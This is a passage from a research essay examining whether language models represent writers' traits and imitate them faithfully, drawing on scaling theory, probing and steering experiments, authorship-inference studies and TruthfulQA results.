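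Over a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, however, the style occurs 10 million times, and the model saves 5 million bits. If one used the model to compress the corpus, including a description of the style would reduce the total size as long as the description was shorter than 5 million bits (about 600 kilobytes). By this measure, learning the styles of many rare writers is worthwhile.

The model has to recognise the writer before knowing the style can improve its predictions. If the writer's starting weight is one in a million, the model needs about 20 bits of evidence before the writer becomes as likely as the generic alternative. Each token in the style supplies an average of 0.5 bits, so this takes about 40 tokens. In a document of 1,000 tokens the delay hardly matters, since the model still gains at least 480 of the possible 500 bits. In a post of 30 tokens, the writer's weight would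 typically reach only about 3% by the end, and the model would gain almost nothing from knowing the style. A name at the top removes the need to gather this evidence. A model that can imitate a rare writer on request may therefore show no sign of it in short texts without a byline.

A network with limited capacity should use it first where it reduces average loss most. Modeling a style reduces average loss by the style's frequency multiplied by the bits saved per token in that style. A style found in one token per thousand, with 0.01 bits saved per token, therefore reduces average loss twenty times as much as the rare style above. Common writers tend to get capacity first, though a very distinctive rare writer can come before a bland common one.

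Writers also share habits, which changes the order of learning again. Suppose 0.3 of the rare writer's 0.5 bits come from habits common to a group, such as Victorian clergymen, whose writing makes up one token in ten thousand. Learning the group's habits lowers average loss by 0.00003 bits per token, while learning this clergyman's remaining quirks lowers it by 0.0000002, or 150 times less. A model should then learn to imitate a generic Victorian clergyman long before it learns to imitate this one, and if asked for him at that stage, it would produce a stereotype.

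### Diminishing returns

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea of learning in order of usefulness into a theory of how loss falls with scale. They assume that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for the $k$-th quantum follows a power law,

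$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how quickly frequency declines with rank. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. As *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) states it, the $k$-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$.

If every quantum saves the same amount each time text calls for it, the loss still to be removed is proportional to the combined frequency of all the quanta that the model lacks. For a model that has learned the first $n$, this gives

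$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_n$ is its loss and $L_\infty$ the loss of a model that has learned everything. On the first six models of the Pythia series, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083. With that value, doubling the number of quanta removes less than 6% of the remaining avoidable loss, and halving the avoidable loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta.

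*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* does not apply its theory to authors. But if characters behaved like quanta, a model could double the number of characters it can simulate while its loss barely fell. Someone who wanted only lower loss would therefore have little reason to care about the last few million characters.

In the theory, two things limit how far down the list a model can get. Each quantum takes up some of the network's capacity, and the training text has to contain enough examples of it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in one formula and points out that repeated passes over the same corpus do not create new rare skills. A larger network would therefore not help with a writer who left too little text.

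The evidence that models learn this way is mixed. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to report whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and each one quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The theory predicted that a subtask one-tenth as frequent would take ten times as long to learn, but it took about six and a half times as long.

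In real language models, most tokens became easier to predict at several model sizes, so each would have to depend on several quanta. Michaud and colleagues accept that treating learning as a smooth process could be simpler. They also tried to find quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which of the network's weights affected their prediction. The group sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory required −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial problem, where the true exponent was −1.4. Because the method is so imprecise, the rough agreement is weak support for the theory.

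A later paper, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, accounts for how modern training methods speed up the learning of rare skills. In this model, the time needed to reach the $n$-th skill grows only in proportion to $n$. With frequencies like those in the artificial problem, a skill ten times further down the list would take 10 times as long to reach, rather than 25 times as in the original theory. Rare characters would still be learned later than common ones, but the delay would be smaller.

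A more basic objection is that loss can follow a power law for other reasons. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which networks trained on random walks through graphs showed power-law scaling, although the data had no explicit power-law structure. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also raises the question of how well settings with a built-in power law represent natural language. A smooth scaling curve is therefore not enough to infer that a model has been adding skills, let alone characters, in order of frequency.

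Another, older explanation is that the data lie on a continuous surface with few dimensions, which a larger model approximates more finely. A forum post titled *neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* derives both explanations from a single model of the data, in which a dataset consists either of one dominant surface or of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. A stronger model mainly simulates more writers if writers form separate clusters, and mainly simulates each one more faithfully if they vary continuously.

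## Whether trained networks represent who is writing

Premise 3 is that training finds networks that predict text by representing traits of writers. A low loss can't establish this, since a network could predict the two spellers perfectly just by counting spellings. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network for information about the writer. They also have to show that the network uses this information to predict text, because it may contain information it doesn't use.

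### Probes and interventions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token of a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values, and the network converts the final values into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call this list the residual stream.

A linear probe is a formula that estimates some fact about a text from the network's activations. To build one for the writer's age, a researcher runs the network on many texts by people of known age, then fits a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the writer's age. The researcher then tests the formula on new texts. A weighted sum is a very simple computation, so if the formula works, the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to estimate age from the words.

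A network's activations come from the text, so even a network with random weights retains some of the text's information. A probe's accuracy means little without comparing it to a probe's accuracy on such a network. A probe also can't show whether the information it detects affects the network's output.

For that, a researcher needs an intervention, which means changing the activations while the network runs and checking whether its predictions change to match. Steering adds a vector to the activations,

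$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

where $x$ is the original list of numbers, $v$ is a direction that goes with the trait, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Patching replaces part of the activations with what the network computed for a different text. Andreas used both kinds of evidence in his toy encyclopedia. His classifier for the author's type was a probe, and starting the network from the average A-type state was an intervention.

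Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change will disrupt any network. An intervention counts as evidence only if the output changes in the expected way and otherwise remains sensible.

### Strong and weak chess players

Chess is a convenient substitute for prose because players have numerical ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on the written moves of 16 million games from the website Lichess. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Their only task was to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and Karvonen did not give them the rules of chess.

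More than 99% of the moves the two networks produced were legal. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300, the smaller network scored 46% and the larger 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks weren't replaying old games.

Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so an estimate of skill should help with prediction. Karvonen first built a probe to estimate White's rating between turns 25 and 35. It was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. Most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor method would have a small average error. Karvonen therefore built a second probe to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right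 88.6% of the time on the smaller network and 90.5% on the larger, against about 70% on networks with random weights.

For the intervention, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a skill vector. The networks then played 5,000 games against Stockfish in each condition, some from the normal starting position and some after 20 random moves.

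| Network and start of game | Win rate, no change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 50 million parameters, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

(The unchanged win rates are a little higher than the earlier ones because Karvonen limited Stockfish's search in a different way.)

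Almost any damage to a chess network would make it lose more often, so the drops in the last column are weaker evidence than the gains, even though over 98% of moves remained legal. The most interesting gains are those after random moves. A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like a game between very bad players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Karvonen suggests that the network then predicts the moves of bad players. Adding the skill vector recovers about half of the win rate lost to the random opening. The network could evidently play better than it did, much as janus claimed that GPT-3 could perform better than its prompts led it to.

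The networks had little room to improve in games from the normal starting position. Karvonen points out that the average rating in the training games was 1,690, which is above the networks' ability, so the networks may already have been playing about as well as they could.

The most effective vector came from the averaged activations. Directions taken from the probe also worked, raising the win rate after random moves to 42.2% for the larger network but only 24.7% for the smaller. The direction easiest to read with a probe therefore does not always affect the output most.

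The networks may be tracking the quality of the moves rather than the skill of a player, but the distinction makes little difference to prediction, because the moves are the network's only evidence of skill and the only thing skill affects. Either way, the network has an internal variable that summarises how someone has played so far and influences the moves it predicts next. This is the kind of representation premise 3 requires, though chess skill is a single trait with an unusually large effect on the text.

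### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use "belief state" to mean the probability of each hidden state in a hidden Markov model, given the tokens so far. An unknown author can be treated as a hidden state that stays the same throughout the document, so the weights in the mixture over authors are a belief state.

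A belief state can contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps forever: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random digit (0 or 1). If an observer starts at an unknown point and reads "01", those digits must have come from steps one and two, so the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. If the observer reads "10" instead, the digits are equally likely to have come from steps two and three or from steps three and one. The next digit is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the one after it is 1 with probability three quarters. The two belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after.

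Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to look for belief states in the activations. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one process the possible points form a fractal. The regression found this fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional activations. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so it was not an artifact of the regression.

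Another of their processes emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 would be a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). This suggests that the network tracks more than the next token, since otherwise its activations for states with the same prediction should coincide. The full pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers, probably because the last layer can discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

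Two writers may be equally likely to use a given next word and still diverge a paragraph later. If networks trained on text behave like these small ones, they represent such writers differently, even though training scores one token at a time.

### Several sources, several traits

Some of the same researchers then considered data from several sources. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues describe a reader as resolving a series of uncertainties about a text's language, genre, author and attitude. Their simplest stand-in for many authors is a bag of biased coins. Each training sequence records the flips of one coin, and the network must infer which coin it is from the flips. When they showed a trained network a fair coin, its loss rose at first, because the first few flips made a biased coin look more likely, and then fell, as their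 theory predicted. With very many coins, the excess loss after $\ell$ flips is about $1/(2\ell)$ nats, or $0.72/\ell$ bits, so doubling the number of flips halves it. Networks might identify a trait that varies continuously among writers just as slowly. Because these experiments measured loss, they show that networks narrow down the source, but not how they do it.

The remaining question is how a network would store several traits at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes into a single stream of tokens that did not indicate there were five. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. Networks with 480-dimensional activations had room for all 242 dimensions and those with 120 did not, but both used about 10, with a separate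 set for each process. When the researchers made the processes depend on each other in a way that separate tracking could not capture, the network still first tracked them separately and only later added dimensions to improve its predictions.

If language models store writers' traits separately, they can easily represent a combination they have never read, which supports the view that they build characters by combining traits. They would also make a typical error at first, missing how traits such as age, region and occupation interact, because these traits are correlated in real people. However, the experiment used synthetic processes, and writers' traits may not separate so neatly.

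Dialogue has more than one speaker to keep track of. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained a transformer on sequences produced by two simple automata that react to each other's output. A probe recovered the ideal belief about each automaton almost perfectly, with $R^2$ of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one automaton with one from a different sequence and left the belief about the other unchanged. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes's rule gives for the altered pair of beliefs, which is strong evidence that the network used the two beliefs separately. The intervention didn't work for every process they tried. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process can be described as two interacting agents, so being able to describe a text this way does not by itself show that it had two speakers.

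### From toy networks to language models

All of these networks learned from artificial data or chess games. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Without further training, they prompted each model with 20,000 letters (such as "F Q V F Q") generated by a hidden Markov model. They used 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly invented and so unlikely to be in the training text.

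Probes recovered the belief states, with peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. In the interventions, substituting an unrelated belief made the models' predictions much worse, while writing in the correct one left them about as good as before. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, did worst. On 10 of the 20 processes in two of the four families, it predicted no better than a rule that uses only the previous letter.

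Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested a situation closer to a reader's. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it in one of eight directions, moving to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. The text still looked ordinary. Each token carried only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the current direction (at most 0.14 bits), less than a third of what the rare writer's style supplied in the earlier example. A network with 110 million parameters was then trained on these documents alone.

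A probe on that network named the current direction 57.7% of the time. An ideal observer with full access to the first model and the switching rules did so 76.2% of the time. The probe's estimates of the full belief state reached an $R^2$ of 0.49, but a control network trained on text that jumped randomly among the eight directions reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of what the probe could read was therefore evidence accumulated from recent words, and only a small part reflected the rule for changing directions. For a trait that stays fixed, such as a writer's age, accumulated evidence is enough. Jerpelea's results on belief states come from probes, so they show that the information was present but not that the network used it.

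Such structure is harder to find in a pretrained model when researchers haven't planted it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for it with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, each active only occasionally. Only one of the candidates it found had support from both prediction and intervention. The paper leaves open whether models represent abstract properties of natural text, such as the mode of discourse, in this form.

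### Guessing traits from ordinary text

Another approach is to ask a model who wrote a text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2023) did this with 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They labelled the profiles by hand for eight traits, including age, sex, income and location, and asked nine language models to guess the traits. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels. Llama-2 was right for 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

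The 85.5% figure covers only about a quarter of the possible labels. Staab and colleagues could label only traits that a person could infer from the profile, and they kept 1,066 labels that they felt reasonably sure of, out of 4,160 (eight traits for each of 520 people). The labels were also the researchers' own judgments, which the writers had not confirmed.

They then ran the comments through commercial software that removes places, names, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the traits that were easiest for a human to infer, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on those of medium difficulty. (On the hardest traits it fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, but those percentages match 9 and 8 right answers out of 13.) GPT-4 was evidently relying on more than explicit statements, and Staab and colleagues mention regional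 slang as one of the remaining clues.

Researchers have since tried to recognise individual authors as well. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a study in which language models, without training for the task, judged whether two pieces of computer code had the same author. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.78 with the correct answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

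In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities a model assigns to tokens to score how well the style of one text carries over to another. With models of similar size, this method outperformed prompting a model for an answer when the task was to decide whether two texts shared an author. Its effectiveness improved consistently with model size.

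This is better evidence for premise 3 than a correct guess about Melbourne. A model might be able to work out a writer's location when asked but not use it when continuing the writer's text. Token probabilities are the model's predictions, so if they separate authors, those predictions depend on something that differs between authors.

The improvements with size are consistent with premise 5, but could have other causes. A larger Llama-2 encodes more facts about Melbourne traffic and follows instructions better, and both would raise its score even if it represented writers no better than the smaller one.

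### Patterns of style and topic

The main objection to premise 3 is that a network could make all these predictions from patterns of style and topic, without any model of a person. On this view, the network doesn't need a variable that means "teenager", because slang predicts more slang and a mention of homework predicts a mention of teachers. *The persona selection model* mentions a general form of this view, in which AI assistants are shallow systems that match inputs to training data.

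Such patterns can be enough to tell sources apart. In a toy corpus from Riechers and colleagues, half the texts mention Mr. Dursley and half mention Mr. Wonka. A network can learn to look back for the last "Mr." and copy the name that followed it. After a single mention, this distinguishes the two sources perfectly without representing either book or its author. Much of the work on authorship could be explained the same way. Two programs by one person may share an indentation style, and the hook turn example requires only an association between a phrase and a city.

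Accurate prediction of the hidden Markov models is also not enough to show that a network represents belief states. Balcells and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B's predictions with those of rules that use only the last few letters. In each family of processes, the rule that matched the model typically used about three to five letters, and they acknowledge that such a rule could explain the model's accuracy. Their case for belief states therefore depends on the probes and interventions. They also found that intermediate activations usually contained enough information for better predictions than the model made, so the model did not use some of the information the probes found.

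Experiments in which a network keeps a summary that affects what it does count against the objection. In the experiment with the 36-state process, networks preserved distinctions that make no difference to the next token, which a direct link from cue to token would not do. Ehrlich and colleagues changed one belief and got the predictions that the new belief implies. In Karvonen's experiment, a single vector built from the middle of ordinary games improved play after openings unlike anything in those games. Separate rules, each linking a position to a move, would not share a direction that improves every move.

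For ordinary text, the nearest equivalent is a set of features that respond to traits such as sarcasm or secrecy in human writing. *The persona selection model* reports that injecting these features into a chat model's activations makes the Assistant show the corresponding traits. Here too, the same feature responds to a trait in other people's text and produces it in the model's own.

A more modest objection remains, which is that the variable may exist but describe a kind of text rather than a kind of person. Formal prose and older writers usually go together on the internet, so a network could use one variable for both and predict text almost as well. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests this with texts whose style contradicts the stereotype for the writer's recorded age. Six leading models misjudged the writers' ages, their confidence did not match their accuracy,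 and they did not correct themselves when they explained their answers.

The errors alone don't show that the models lack a representation of age. Formal prose is evidence of an older writer, so even an ideal reader would be wrong about an unusually formal seventeen-year-old, though it would be suitably unsure. The same paper describes a study by Wyss and Overdorf (2025) of software that attributes social-media posts to authors. They found no measurable demographic bias when the true author was among the candidates, but when they removed the true author, the software tended to pick someone from the same demographic group. As with the generic Victorian clergyman, the group is easier to recognise than the individual.

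Steering could help separate the two possibilities. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that distinguishes young writers from old ones and uses it to steer a model towards young writers while it continues a formal letter. If the direction represents register, the wording should become more casual and the content should stay much the same. If it represents age, the letter might stay formal, but the writer should mention exams instead of grandchildren.

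## Whether better prediction makes a sampled character more faithful

Premise 4 is that text sampled from a network behaves like the character the network represents. The evidence so far concerns what networks represent, but a network could represent a writer well and still produce text that the writer would never write. To judge the text, one first has to decide what it should match.

### What a character can be faithful to

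Someone who asks a model to speak as Richard III might want the historical man, most of whose private opinions are lost, the king as he appears in the surviving letters and proclamations, or the witty murderer in Shakespeare's play, which far more people have read than the letters. A model could match Shakespeare's character perfectly and still misrepresent the real man almost completely.

Training rewards only fidelity to text, because loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to tokens that people wrote. Suppose that novelists wrote 80% of the speech that the training text attributes to farmers, and that farmers wrote the rest. If a prompt says only that a farmer is speaking, a perfect predictor will produce a novelist's farmer four times out of five. A weaker model might produce a vaguer farmer, so better prediction could make the stereotype more vivid. The model would also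 learn the conventions of fiction, such as that detectives usually find the murderer. A prompt written as a letter to a farming newspaper would make the model more likely to simulate a real farmer, so prompting is part of the remedy.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, could produce code whose structure reflected stereotypes about gender, race and class.

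A person's own words are a selective record too. Many people review a restaurant only after a very good or very bad meal, so a model that reproduced someone's reviews exactly would still be a poor guide to what they thought of most meals. One way to test fidelity to the person is to compare the simulation with their survey answers or observed behaviour. A model could get better at predicting text without doing better on that test.

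### Predicting writers and being one

How closely a text matches a character is a separate question from how the model produces the text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can require more ability than its writers have.

One of his examples uses hash functions, which turn a text into a short code and are easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can publish a list of codes, each followed by the text it came from, but a model would have to reverse the function to predict the text from the code. Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. A scientist already knows the results she is reporting, a journalist knows what happened that day, and a rapper may have spent an hour on a verse that the model must predict one token at a time.

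Predicting which mistake a person will make takes more knowledge of that person than making the mistake does. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone by guessing that person's mistakes and then making them. If she guesses correctly, the audience sees an error-prone character, but she need not be error-prone herself. He concludes that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors", and that it would be surprising if they thought as humans do, since they are trained on a different and harder task.

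This shows that a model's success at predicting people does not imply that it works like a person inside, though the word "simulator" suggests it does. Premise 4 is unaffected, because the actress gives an accurate performance.

Some readers objected that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, not what kind of system the training produces. Others pointed out that a task's difficulty depends on how well it has to be done. No human could predict the internet perfectly, but actual networks are nowhere near perfect. A network could fail on every hash and its average loss would hardly change, because lists of hashes are so rare.

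Sampling plausible text is also easier than predicting the actual text. Yudkowsky imagines someone inventing the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a mind so powerful that it gives "mongo" a 20% chance in advance. A much weaker model could spread its probability over thousands of similar nonsense words and pick one. It would rarely produce "mongo", but the result would still sound like somebody making up words. A model with little information about a person can therefore write plausibly as that kind of person, but to match the individual it would have to predict that person's particular words well.

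A critical review posted under janus's "Simulators" uses Yudkowsky's argument to reject the strong reading of "simulator", in which the network runs a model of the writer forward in time. Defenders of janus reply that the weaker reading, which concerns only the sampling process, is enough. The reviewer objects that this reading fits almost any system that runs in steps, including the game-playing program AlphaZero. One defender answers that AlphaZero can't take the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and continue like him, because its training taught it to play strong moves rather than match a source. Similarly, a commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that people use "GPT" for two things, one of which deserves to be called a simulator.

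The Carlsen example is enough for premise 4, which concerns outputs. But how a model produces matching outputs affects where it will stop matching. For example, a model could imitate a child who forgets to carry when adding in three ways. It could skip the carry, work out the right sum and then change it, or recall wrong answers that children often give. All three methods could do equally well on sums that appear in the training text. On unusual sums, a model that relied on recall would fail, and one that changed correct answers might make errors that no child makes. Tests on familiar material therefore can't show that a model will be faithful in unfamiliar situations.

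### When a faithful character should be wrong

Unlike the actress, real models also make mistakes of their own. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had failed to learn multiplication. It also wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, repeating something that people often write. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call this second kind of error an imitative falsehood. They reasoned that larger models should make fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second.

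They wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, put them to several models after a prompt of trivia questions, and marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as true if it contained nothing false, so "no comment" was true but uninformative. The results for GPT-3 were as follows.

| Parameters | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% |
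| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 12.6% | 68.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.4% |
| 175 billion | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.6% |

The largest model gave the most false answers, but it also gave slightly more true and informative ones than the smallest. The small models often avoided false answers by being vague. When asked about the smashed mirror, the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. As the models grew, definite answers replaced vague ones, and most of the new answers were false.

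Lin and colleagues checked that the questions were not simply confusing. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into plain trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. In writing 437 of the 817 questions, they had also discarded candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which made the test harder for that model in particular. On the other 380, the largest GPT-3 still had a lower average truth score than the smallest (0.28 against 0.38), though the gap was somewhat smaller than on the full set (0.21 against 0.33). GPT-Neo/J, a separate family that the questions were not filtered against, showed a similar decline, from 43.6% true at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion.

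Andreas's account of this experiment showed that the prompt mattered more than model size. However, his figure of about 38% true answers for an ordinary prompt is higher than the largest model's 20.4% here.

These results fit premise 4, but they don't measure fidelity, because nobody checked how often the people being imitated would have been wrong. The only human comparison was one participant who had internet access and answered 94% of the questions truthfully. Someone who does well at trivia probably knows that broken mirrors are harmless, so a faithful imitation of that person would give the correct answer.

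Lin and colleagues report that this trend reversed in three newer models, with truthfulness slowly rising again among the largest versions. Gopher's developers had filtered its training text more heavily, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for honesty. Without that training, larger versions of Anthropic's model were less truthful than smaller ones, as with GPT-3.

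*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares models of different sizes within 14 families, including Pythia, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. At small sizes, scores on TruthfulQA fell as scores on a reasoning test rose. Above a size that differed between families, both scores rose together. In families with carefully selected training text, such as Phi, they rose together at every size tested.

One possible explanation is that a better predictor recognises that questions like the one about broken mirrors are usually followed by a correction. Lin and colleagues cite Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions among the sources for their true answers. If this explanation is right, the default character changed from someone who repeats the superstition to someone who debunks it, and both could be accurate imitations. The questions have also been public since 2021, so later models may have learned the answers.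 In either case, a high score doesn't show whether a large model can still play a superstitious person when a prompt calls for one.

Errors are easier to score in programming because one can run the code. Chen and colleagues gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The example solutions were either all correct or all contained a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

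Part of that growth comes from the models' different starting scores. In the paper's ordinary tests, the smallest version of Codex solved 2% of such problems at the first attempt and the largest solved 29%, so the bugs could lower the smallest version's score by only a few points. Chen and colleagues also considered whether the bugs merely confused the model, but thought this unlikely to be a large factor because the GitHub code Codex was trained on contains plenty of similar mistakes. As in TruthfulQA, the researchers counted errors without checking whether a careless programmer would make the same ones.

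Chen and colleagues suggest labelling training code by quality and then putting the high-quality label in the prompt. The model tends to match the programmer whose code it is continuing, and the label would indicate that this programmer is good.

### Human variety in the next word

To be faithful to a group, a model needs the right spread of answers as well as plausible ones. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested this with the Provo Corpus, for which about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 passages. The researchers drew 40 words from a model at each point in a set of test passages and calculated the total variation distance,

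$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_w |p(w) - q(w)|,$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of people who guessed the word $w$ and $q(w)$ is its share of the model's samples. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the people and the model have no word in common.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters, base model) | Mistral-7B-Instruct (7 billion, chat model) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.61 | 0.81 |
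| After training on the passages as published | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| After training on people's guesses | 0.55 | 0.50 |

When Groot and colleagues split the people into two groups, the groups differed by 0.44. Each group had only about 20 people, and small samples differ more by chance, so 0.44 is probably too lenient a target and the models' real shortfall is larger than it looks.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size, since Mistral had gone through post-training and GPT-2 had not. But the larger model started further from the human spread and ended closer to it, which suggests that it was capable of human-like variety but did not show it by default. The extra training also made Mistral worse at factual questions with a single right answer.

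Training on the published passages made almost no difference, possibly because readers' guesses need not follow the same distribution as authors' words. People in the Provo Corpus were guessing what an author had written, and an author may choose a word that few readers would expect. A perfect predictor of published text would match authors' word choices, so it might still look less human on this test than a second group of readers.

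### Blends and arbitrary picks

Even when the probabilities are right, the character depends on how the program samples from them. Suppose a vague prompt leaves the two spellers from the earlier example equally likely. The prediction for the first "grey" or "gray" then blends both authors' habits. Once the program has drawn a spelling, the weights shift towards the author who prefers it, and after a few more choices the text nearly always clearly matches one author. The mixture's probability for a whole text is a weighted average over authors, so sampling from an ideal predictor is equivalent to picking an author at random, according to the starting weights, and writing as that author throughout. Each run therefore gives a coherent but arbitrarily chosen character.

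Always taking the most probable token gives a blend instead. Suppose 60% of a group give the majority answer to each of ten unrelated questions. The most probable answers describe a person who agrees with the majority on all ten, but only $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, of the group fit that description.

Lin and colleagues used this method in their main experiment. If 40% of writers would repeat a superstition and the rest would give a variety of other answers, the method could make the model repeat the superstition on every run. This may have exaggerated the number of errors, but it doesn't explain why larger models were less truthful, since the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared the probabilities of prewritten answers.

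### Writers the model has barely read

Most people have published too little for a model to learn their style in training, so the model has to infer it from a sample in the prompt. Here even an ideal predictor falls short. Suppose writers choose "whilst" over "while" 20% of the time on average, and that the predictor's knowledge of how writers vary counts for as much as five earlier choices, one of them "whilst". (In statistics, this is a beta distribution.) A woman who writes "whilst" 80% of the time supplies a sample in which she does so in four cases out of five. The predictor's estimate of her rate is

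$$\frac{1 + 4}{5 + 5} = 0.5.$$

If her sample contained fifty choices and forty of them were "whilst", the estimate would still be only 0.75. Runs vary around the estimate because each run picks one of the writers who might have produced the sample. With the short sample, only about one run in fifty would use "whilst" as often as she does.

The estimate of 0.5 is sound as a prediction. Most people who write "whilst" four times in a short sample are less attached to it than she is, so a guess nearer the average gives the lowest loss. But such guesses shift imitations of people who aren't famous towards the average, and the shift is largest for the most distinctive people. Famous writers are affected much less, because the training text contains thousands of their choices and the model can draw on them given only a name.

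A stronger model can improve the imitation by learning which habits occur together. If people who write "whilst" also tend to use semicolons and long sentences, those features of the woman's sample are further evidence about her.

Success with famous authors is therefore a poor guide to how well a model imitates anybody else. A fair test would compare the model's text with new text by the same person and with text by similar people. If the model's text resembled both equally, the model would have captured only what the person shares with the group.

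### Drift over long texts

A discrepancy too small to notice in one token can become obvious over many pages. Suppose a model's loss on a writer's text is 0.01 bits per token higher than the ideal predictor's. A judge who knew both sets of probabilities would gain an average of 0.01 bits of evidence from each token the writer wrote. After 1,000 tokens this adds up to 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the writer, not the model, produced the text. To be equally convincing over a text ten times as long, the model would need a gap ten times smaller.

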